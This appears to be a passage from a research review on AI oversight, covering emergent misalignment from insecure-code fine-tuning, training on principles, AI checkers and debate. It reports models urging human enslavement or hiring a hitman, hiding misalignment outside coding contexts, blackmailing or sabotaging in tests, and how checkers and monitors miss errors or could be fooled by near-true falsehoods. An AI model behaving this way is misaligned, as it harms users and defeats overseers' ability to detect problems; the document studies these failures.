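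One remedy that doesn't need correct labels is to reward the student for confidence, even when it disagrees with the supervisor. This raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about half to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the same diagnosis with theory and experiments, concluding that the student's limits come mainly from the supervisor and the training objective. It recommends using a well-calibrated supervisor and not training the student for too long.

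These results may make human oversight look more promising than it is. Larger students copied fewer of the small models' errors, perhaps because they had never learned to predict what a small model would say. Future models will have read much human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues therefore worry that a model might say what its overseer would say, which is the same outcome Christiano worried about with the instrumental policy.

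The averaging also depends on the questions having something in common. If a supervisor gives the wrong telephone number for Ana, correct numbers for everyone else don't help the student find hers. Random errors are easy to remove from claims that follow a rule, but to correct an arbitrary fact, the overseer needs several independent records of it.

Using several overseers with different biases might help, because their wrong answers would differ and the right one could still be the most common. The closest test is Krestnikov's experiment with several false rules, in which the share of the right answer didn't rise. But those models had only 3.5 million parameters, and at that size they didn't favour the truth even over random errors.

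### From insecure code to bad advice

Training can also spread behaviours that none of the training examples contain. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) gives a fuller account. The dataset had 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. After training, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user unhappy with her husband hire a hitman. It gave such answers to a selected set of ordinary questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

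Two comparisons suggest that the model learned something about the assistant's character and not only about code. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The request meant that the assistant was helping the user instead of secretly harming them. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples suggest, though they haven't established the mechanism.

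Training data other than code can produce the same effect. The same researchers also trained a model to continue lists of numbers. The example continuations came from a model that had been told to be evil, but the training data left out that instruction. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave harmful answers to questions about other topics, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families it tested, including one with 397 billion parameters.

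Later training can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It gave almost no bad answers on the standard test, but when the instructions mentioned coding, it gave a substantial number on two of the eight test questions. An overseer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have approved it.

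Some reports of quick repair were also misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Is the broad behaviour simpler?

"Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". If all the training examples are about medicine, both rules fit them equally well, and a learner biased towards short rules would learn the broad one.

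Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a harmless case. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on unclear requests and suitable replies so that it would ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". The researchers explain that a model trained on too many examples of "if X then Y" may learn "always do Y". Since X was true in nearly all their examples, the condition did nothing to improve the model's predictions.

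Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that in emergent misalignment, the broad behaviour is easier to induce than the narrow one. To obtain models without the broad behaviour, they added a training penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues instead looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with narrow solutions being hard to reach, but it covers only the schedules they tried.

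The change to the network can also be tiny. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the broad behaviour. Such an adapter changes a grid of weights in only one direction, so for a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, it takes about 10,000 numbers to specify instead of 25 million. The broad behaviour is therefore highly compressible for a model that already knows how to give both good and bad advice. This would be evidence that the broad behaviour is simpler than the narrow one only if the narrow one needed a larger change.

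The main difficulty with the explanation is that the behaviour spreads unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt was from the planned training data in the model's internal representations. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the best correlation, and both choices make the correlation look stronger. But under the same settings, the correlation for the models before harmful training was only −0.07.

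The format of the training data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of harmful answers fell by 52.5% on average. They found no single "misalignment direction" inside the models. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code was unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it behave worse.

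A model that had learned "always do harm" should do harm regardless of format and topic. These results look more like a habit that spreads to similar situations and weakens in less similar ones. Simplicity may still explain why the habit spreads beyond medicine, but similarity better explains where it appears.

### A preference nobody could guess

If a model already has a concept, it may be possible to bring it out without any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for the set of labels that the model finds most coherent. Suppose the task is to decide which of many solutions to mathematical problems are correct. The method works roughly as follows:

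1. Label a few solutions at random, for instance eight.
2. Pick another solution and ask the model which label it would predict from the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked as correct.
4. Keep the new label if it makes the whole set more coherent, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Repeat, revising earlier labels where necessary.

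The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others, I(D) counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), coherence in this sense is negative description length, where the pretrained model determines the length. The search therefore looks for labels that can be described briefly using the knowledge in the pretrained model.

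On mathematical correctness and on a test about common misconceptions, models trained on the labels from this search did as well as models trained on correct labels. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Labels from those people would have given overseers a poor guide to what the model could do.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The model had to pick the better poem without being told about this preference, and it did no better than guessing.

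Nothing in the poems indicates that this reader prefers the sun to the moon or the sea, because the preference is an arbitrary fact about one person. That was the obstacle, rather than the rule's length, since "prefer the poem with the word sun" is very short. If the favourite word could be any of 50,000 equally likely words, identifying it takes about 15.6 bits. Each labelled pair gives at most one bit, so even an ideal learner would need about 16 labels. Without labels, a learner gets no information about the word, however capable it is.

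The method has a related weakness when the answer does follow a rule. It rewards labels that fit together, and Krestnikov's models show that falsehoods can do so as well as the truth. The method's success on common misconceptions is encouraging, because a popular false belief is the kind of error a language model might score as coherent. But the researchers could confirm it only because they had the correct labels.

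### Training on principles

A developer who wants a model to behave well in new situations can give it examples of good behaviour, a list of rules, or the reasons behind the rules. Reasons should help if the model can use one principle to derive many rules it was never taught.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained a set of preferences. In the first copy's documents, a preference for cream cheese over Brie came from valuing affordable things, while in the second copy's it came from valuing American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics.

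The conversations about cheese were consistent with both values, but the earlier documents made one of them the natural continuation. This is good evidence that how a behaviour spreads depends on what the model already knows as well as on the examples.

They then compared three documents that set out the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added enough detailed rules to match the second in length. The test put a model in charge of a company's email, where it could leak information or endanger someone to avoid being replaced. Reasons and extra rules both reduced bad behaviour. The two differed more in how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm, which one model did in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons.

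The longer list of rules generalized better than the short one despite being less compressible, which complicates the explanation based on compression. Reasons may therefore help partly by adding detail about the intended behaviour, and only partly by stating a principle.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The best dataset contained advice to users who faced a dilemma, rather than examples of the assistant facing one, and achieved the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data.

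These examples differed in more than the reasons they gave. Anthropic's model Claude had also revised its draft answers to fit the company's written principles, and leaving out that step raised the rate of bad behaviour to 19%. That makes it hard to separate the effect of explaining a principle from the effect of giving better advice.

A newer experiment found almost no benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of a 20-billion-parameter model on the same five rules. One was given no reason for the rules, one was told that they applied because its constitution assigned them, and one was told that four of them followed from the fifth, which was to support America. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, and all three became about equally willing to answer harmful requests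 disguised as mathematical problems. In a separate test that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the two versions they compared differed no more than repeated runs of the same version did.

Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason for honesty, so their result doesn't refute the earlier ones. They also asked a harder question, which is whether a principle survives later training that rewards the opposite. A principle that doesn't survive may still help a model extend its training to new cases.

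Even unrelated later training can remove the benefit. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about well- or badly-behaved AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason step by step. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

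An overseer also can't check whether a model has adopted a principle by asking the model to state it. Google DeepMind's early model versions could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled Anthropic's principles better tended to blackmail less, but a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular model acts on the principles it can recall.

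### Does simplicity explain what spreads?

The claim that simple behaviours generalize explains something only if researchers can judge how simple a behaviour is before seeing whether it spreads. Otherwise, they can always label the behaviours that spread as simple and the others as complicated.

The number of words in a rule is a poor measure of its compressibility. The preference for the sun takes only a few words to state, but the model couldn't find it. Krestnikov's false rule with 64 stored numbers is longer than the one with a single number, but models didn't resist it more. Length relative to what a model already knows is a better measure. It fits the cheese experiment, in which earlier documents changed which value came naturally, and the success of Wen and colleagues with concepts the models already had.

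This relative measure could be tested using the sum that Christiano proposed for imitative generalisation. Two possible descriptions of the assistant in the insecure-code data are "it wants to harm people" and "it writes insecure code but is otherwise kind". Before training, one could use the original model to estimate how probable each description is and how well each predicts the 6,000 answers. If both predict the answers equally well, the trained model should behave as the more probable description says, and one could check whether it does. Repeating this for many datasets would show whether simplicity predicts more than the similarity measured by Li, Dai and colleagues.

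So far, the evidence supports only the claim that models readily learn predictable patterns, whether true or false, and tend to drop a condition that their training examples never test. A developer who wants a model to do Y only when X is true therefore needs examples in which X is false and the model doesn't do Y.

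## Experiments with AI models checking answers

An overseer also has to decide which of a trained model's answers to accept. Developers often leave this to a second AI model, or ask the same model to recheck its answers. This works best if models are better at judging answers than at producing them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after a checker has filtered them, minus their accuracy before:

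gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the checker and J is average accuracy. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, and w turns that score into a decision to keep or discard the answer, so f[w(û_g)] stands for the answers that remain.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. A checker accepts 32 of the right answers and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 44 accepted answers, 73% are right, so the gap between accuracy before and after checking is 33 points. If the checker had accepted 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, accuracy would have stayed at 40% and the gap would have been zero.

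### Trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues had each model play both roles. It answered every question 128 times and then judged each answer once. They used 3,610 trivia questions from a collection called Natural Questions and 288 small Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and 2-by-2 block of a 4-by-4 grid must contain the numbers 1 to 4. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen-2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

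| Parameters | Trivia, unfiltered | Gap | Sudoku, unfiltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku, to 25.8%, but hardly changed its accuracy on trivia. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a trivia question only if it learned the fact in training, and that rechecking its answer adds little. The comparison isn't exact, because the models reasoned in writing before judging a Sudoku, while the trivia figures come from the probability they gave to the word "Correct".

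The smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku, although it is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. Checking a finished 4-by-4 grid only requires reading twelve groups of four numbers and comparing the grid with the numbers given at the start. The 7-billion-parameter model produced nearly three correct grids per puzzle on average in its 128 attempts, so there were correct grids for a reliable checker to find. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematical checking in training but little checking of Sudokus.

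Repeating the process doesn't help for long. When Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems and then filtered again, the gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models couldn't recognize correct answers they rarely gave.

### Which tasks gain from a checker

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran a broader comparison, with 37 models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They measured verifier gain:

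gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so the first checker in the example above also has a gain of 33 points.

The two measures can differ when there are several questions. Suppose a solver always gets one question right and another wrong, and the checker accepts only the answers to the first. All the accepted answers are right, compared with half of the original ones, so the gain is 50 percentage points. But the checker hasn't found a right answer to the second question, because the solver never gave one. A checker can thus also raise verifier gain by recognizing which questions the solver can't answer, which is useful if the overseer can leave a question open.

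Lu and colleagues found that checkers helped more with school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT than with general knowledge and specialist science. In 3SAT, the solver must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Like Sudoku, it is much easier to check than to solve. Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

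The paper puts matrix multiplication in the group with smaller gains and explains that verifying a matrix product "offers no such shortcut". That explanation is wrong, since Freivalds' check with random vectors is such a shortcut, but the check saves little on small matrices. For two 10-by-10 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications, while the check takes about 300 steps per round and needs several rounds. The small gains show how well these models checked matrix products, and a checker that ran a short program could do much better.

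### Recognizing an answer before being able to give it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reached a different conclusion from the discussion so far, which suggests that facts are a poor subject for AI checkers. The researchers invented 150 facts that nobody could have known before, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), at two sizes each, on these sentences. After every pass through the data, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could tell if a proposed cure was right.

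All the models learned to recognize the answers before they could produce them. At some points in training, a model judged answers far better than chance but could hardly produce any. This gap usually closed with more training, although it remained in the smallest Phi-4 model at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, did not reveal the gap because it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

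Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon could no longer produce the invented answers, but their ability to recognize them declined slowly and then levelled off.

Another experiment replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. None of the sentences stated that the old answer no longer held, and updates in ordinary text rarely do. If a firm moves its deliveries from Thursday to Friday and trains its assistant on documents that mention only Friday, the assistant may confirm either day.

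However, the recognition test was fairly easy. Davidson and colleagues used real diseases for the wrong pairings, asking, for example, whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. They had a good reason, since nobody can say for certain that an imaginary drug doesn't cure a particular imaginary disease. But a model could pass by accepting any pairing of two familiar invented names, without knowing which drug went with which disease. The test may therefore have overstated how early the models recognized particular facts.

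### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024, using wrong answers that were harder to spot. They asked the models for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, on particular days, the final scores of NBA basketball games, and the winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. They then asked the models to judge the right answer and an altered one. The altered index values were off by up to 2%, the basketball scores were off by one to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers were wrong.

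The experiment used these topics because people write a lot about the stock market, less about basketball games and very little about old lottery draws. There was no way to count how often each fact appeared in the training data, but the results followed the expected order. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither give nor recognize the answer. They could recognize it for better-covered facts, and do both for the best-covered ones. Recent events reached the point where models could do both sooner than old ones, and the lottery numbers never fully reached it for any year.

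Averaged over the three topics, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Gives the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

A guess almost never produces a full basketball score, but it gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. Subtracting the first column from the average of the other two therefore doesn't measure how useful the checker is. GPT 5.4 nano has a gap of 39 points and GPT 5.4 only 28, even though nano was no better than chance as a checker. Davidson and colleagues define a corrected score that subtracts the 50% expected from guessing, but their comparison of model sizes doesn't use it.

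Having the models reason for longer barely changed how often they judged answers correctly. GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of right answers instead of 82%, but rejected 61% of wrong ones instead of 64%. Some of the reasoning was about how the questions were probably written rather than about the facts. Asked about a lottery draw from August 2002, one model wrote that it couldn't look up the numbers, but accepted them because statements in questions like this are often taken from real records.

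### A disputed basketball score

Davidson and colleagues also describe a dispute between two people, Alice and Bob, about the final score of a basketball game in 2013. Alice is right. For games from this period, GPT 5.4 gives the right score 50% of the time, accepts the right score 80% of the time and rejects a wrong one 88% of the time. If Alice and Bob each ask it to check their own score, and the two verdicts are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

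| GPT 5.4 accepts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both scores | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither score | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one of the scores, that score is Alice's about 97% of the time. Asking the model for the score would have produced Alice's half the time and otherwise mostly a third score, which would not have settled the dispute. The model is thus better at judging this dispute than one would expect from its recall.

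The 88% applies to scores that the researchers had altered at random, and a more plausible error may be harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues found this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart. When they asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, the models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that rank in the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten. A deceptive model could exploit this by giving its overseer a falsehood close to the truth.

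### Where the answer comes from

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on facts, while Davidson and colleagues found a large one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap had already closed in the earlier study because the training data covered the trivia so well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly. It seems more important that Song and colleagues had models filter their own guesses, whereas Davidson and colleagues showed them answers from other sources.

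Suppose a model was trained on text that gives someone's birthday but retained only that it is in April. If asked for the date, it picks a day in April and is right one time in 30. If someone else proposes a date, it accepts any day in April and rejects all others. It therefore recognizes the birthday well, always accepting the true date and rejecting about 92% of the wrong ones (335 of 364). But filtering its own guesses does not improve its accuracy, because they are all in April. The month takes about 3.6 bits to store and the full date about 8.5, so recognition can work with less than half the information.

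In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities on the same questions. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse was or which company made a vehicle. Each model gave its best answer and then 1,000 more at random. A small classifier, trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right, picked the one it rated most likely to be right.

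The models' first answers were right 21.2% of the time. Having a classifier pick the best of the models' own guesses raised this only to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list wherever it was missing, the classifier chose correctly 32.0% of the time. For about 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

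One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 was most likely to answer BMW. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first, though Gemma never gave that exact answer. When asked for its judgement, Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" as equally likely to be right. An overseer who only asks a model for its opinion may therefore get less information from it than the classifier did.

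Together, these studies suggest that for arbitrary facts, a checker is most useful when someone else supplies the answer. This is usually the case in oversight, where one model answers and another checks. But the answering model may have read the same text as the checker, and its wrong answers are probably more plausible than random alterations.

The fact must also have appeared in the checker's training data. If a person's birthday never appeared there, the checker can't recall even the month, and its verdict is no more accurate than the coin flip in Kalai and colleagues' proof. Verdicts on the most obscure facts in Davidson and colleagues' tests were also no better than chance. However, a model can check a Sudoku grid it was never trained on if it can apply the rules.

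### Checking one's own work

Models tend to judge their own mistakes correct. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when the checker was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted their own wrong answers more often.

They also measured how similar different models' written solutions were. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers and gained less when their own solutions resembled the solver's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, developers will find it harder to choose a checker whose mistakes differ from the solver's.

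Self-checking adds little partly because of bias, and partly because some models have already checked their work while solving the problem, so they have less to gain from checking it again. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

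A lenient checker could also accept many wrong answers without favouring its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates leniency from self-favouring on questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers from themselves and from other models without being told who had written them. After adjusting for each checker's general leniency, the study found that models were still more likely to accept their own errors.

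### A different checker or a better one

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, changed only the checker. Small models solved each mathematics or science problem four times, and if the answers disagreed, a checker examined the solutions. On three benchmarks, a stronger, independent checker improved accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points over taking the most common answer. When the small models checked their own solutions, accuracy was 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below that baseline.

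Self-checking can do harm because the vote already contains information about which answer is right. Suppose an answer with three of the four votes is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). A model's approval of the one-vote answer should overturn the vote only if the model approves right answers more than 12 times as often as wrong ones. The small models approved their own solutions about ten times as often as the independent checker did, so their approval carried little information.

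Agrawal and colleagues found that the same checker did better when it could reason freely than when it had to quote the relevant parts of the problem and test each solution's assumptions one by one, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. They had also expected these steps to help.

The successful checker was both independent of the solvers and stronger than them, so this experiment doesn't show whether independence or strength mattered. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers some evidence that strength matters more. A lightweight second model did no better as a reviewer than a model reviewing its own work. They scored 27.0% and 27.1%, respectively, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The choice of reviewer made a larger difference, but the comparison was too uncertain to be conclusive.

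In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from other families chose better answers on all seven benchmarks than a single model judging its own candidate answers. This supports the case against self-checking, but the panel's advantage may also come from what its other members know.

Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with a more capable checker and shrank with a more capable solver, whose errors were harder to spot. Overseers will lack a stronger checker when they supervise the most capable models. If the checker stays the same while the solver improves, checking will gradually achieve less.

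### When two models make the same mistake

Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a checker that thinks differently from the solver. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps when two models judge the same claims. They used 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and measured how often both accepted a false claim. They call this false agreement, and its rate is

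FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that rate rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

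Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity and measured correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results suggest that an overseer should consider a checker's accuracy before its family. They don't contradict Lu and colleagues, who studied models checking written solutions, where a shared way of reasoning may matter more.

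Commercial models share errors too. In Davidson and colleagues' basketball test, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong score 17.2% of the time, 2.3 times as often as expected if their errors had been independent. For arbitrary facts, one obvious cause would be a shared source. If two models were trained on the same obituary with a misprinted date of birth, they will confirm each other's mistake, even if they belong to different model families.

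An overseer can detect some shared errors without consulting a source. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one had to be true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, and the overseer can tell without knowing any arithmetic. On three of the datasets, when typical pairs of models agreed on a claim, that claim was false in 8–37% of cases. Contradictions alone were enough to prove errors in 2–11% of cases.

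In many of the remaining errors, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Their answers were consistent, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. An overseer can find a mistake about sixty-one and seventy-two by counting, but if both models reject someone's true birthday and accept the same wrong date, the overseer has to find a birth record.

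## Experiments with judges who know less than the AI

People also find short rules easier to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, the psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000) showed participants drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number, with two options for each. Every possible amoeba appeared on one screen, with the members of an invented species in the top half and the rest in the bottom half. After 10 to 20 seconds the screen disappeared, and participants had to say whether each amoeba belonged to the species.

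Feldman looked for the shortest formula that picks out the members using only "and", "or" and "not", and counted the mentions of features in it. With three features there are eight possible amoebas, so listing four members one by one takes 12 mentions. If the members are the four with unshaded nuclei, one mention is enough. If the amoeba with shaded, large, round nuclei replaces the one with unshaded, large, round nuclei, the shortest formula becomes "unshaded and not both large and round, or shaded and large and round", which takes six. This one exception adds five mentions, almost half of the 11 that the rule saved.

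Across 41 types of species and 215 participants, people made more mistakes as the shortest formula grew longer, and fewer when the members were the smaller group. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. For species with the same number of features and members, formula length alone explained from 37% to 98% of the variation.

Participants had already seen every amoeba before the test, so the experiment measured how well they remembered a species, not how well they generalized to new cases. The formula lengths also depend on the vocabulary. In experiments since 1961, people had the most trouble with species whose members have either none or exactly two of three features. Feldman's formula for such a species mentions features ten times, but it would need only three mentions if the vocabulary included "an even number of". Length predicts difficulty here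 because Feldman's vocabulary leaves that phrase out, and people presumably don't use it much in their thinking either.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it extends beyond such simple categories. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learned other categories, including highly irregular ones. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of the time took the rival view that people store examples without forming any rule.

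Unlike Feldman's participants, an overseer applying a rule with many exceptions can consult the written rule. But someone who reviews hundreds of outputs a day probably works from memory much of the time. If reviewers remember the main rule and forget the exceptions, their errors will be systematic, the kind that a model trained on their judgements is most likely to copy.

### Stories the judge can't read

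A judge may understand the rules and still lack the facts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation using science fiction stories. The judge saw a hard question about a story and two possible answers, but not the story. Two debaters who could read the story argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In both conditions, the experts could include short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

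Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took questions from the same collection but used only AI models as experts. Their judges were people in some trials and AI models in others. The judges chose the right answer this often:

| Study | Judges | Experts | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
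| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They point out that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, as a liar could with the supplier's unrecorded promise. The judges did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

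Judges needed to see very little of the source. Human debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of a story, or about 970 of 27,700 characters. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the speaker leaves out the next sentence, but in a debate the opponent can quote that sentence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

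Debate probably has no advantage in the second row of the table because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human experts. It was also less convincing as a consultant defending the wrong answer, with judges right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a human consultant. Consultants who defend wrong answers more convincingly should make judges less accurate. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that as they made the experts more persuasive, judges became less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate.

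### Questions with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on questions about articles that only the debaters could read, and on questions in mathematics, coding, logic and science for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On the questions about articles, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was alone. But every judge did better still when it could read the article itself.

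When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over a judge working alone. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate than alone, and the change for Gemini Pro 1.0 was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate, though it was judging debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on a logic task and traced 11 to the judge's faulty reasoning. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use the point.

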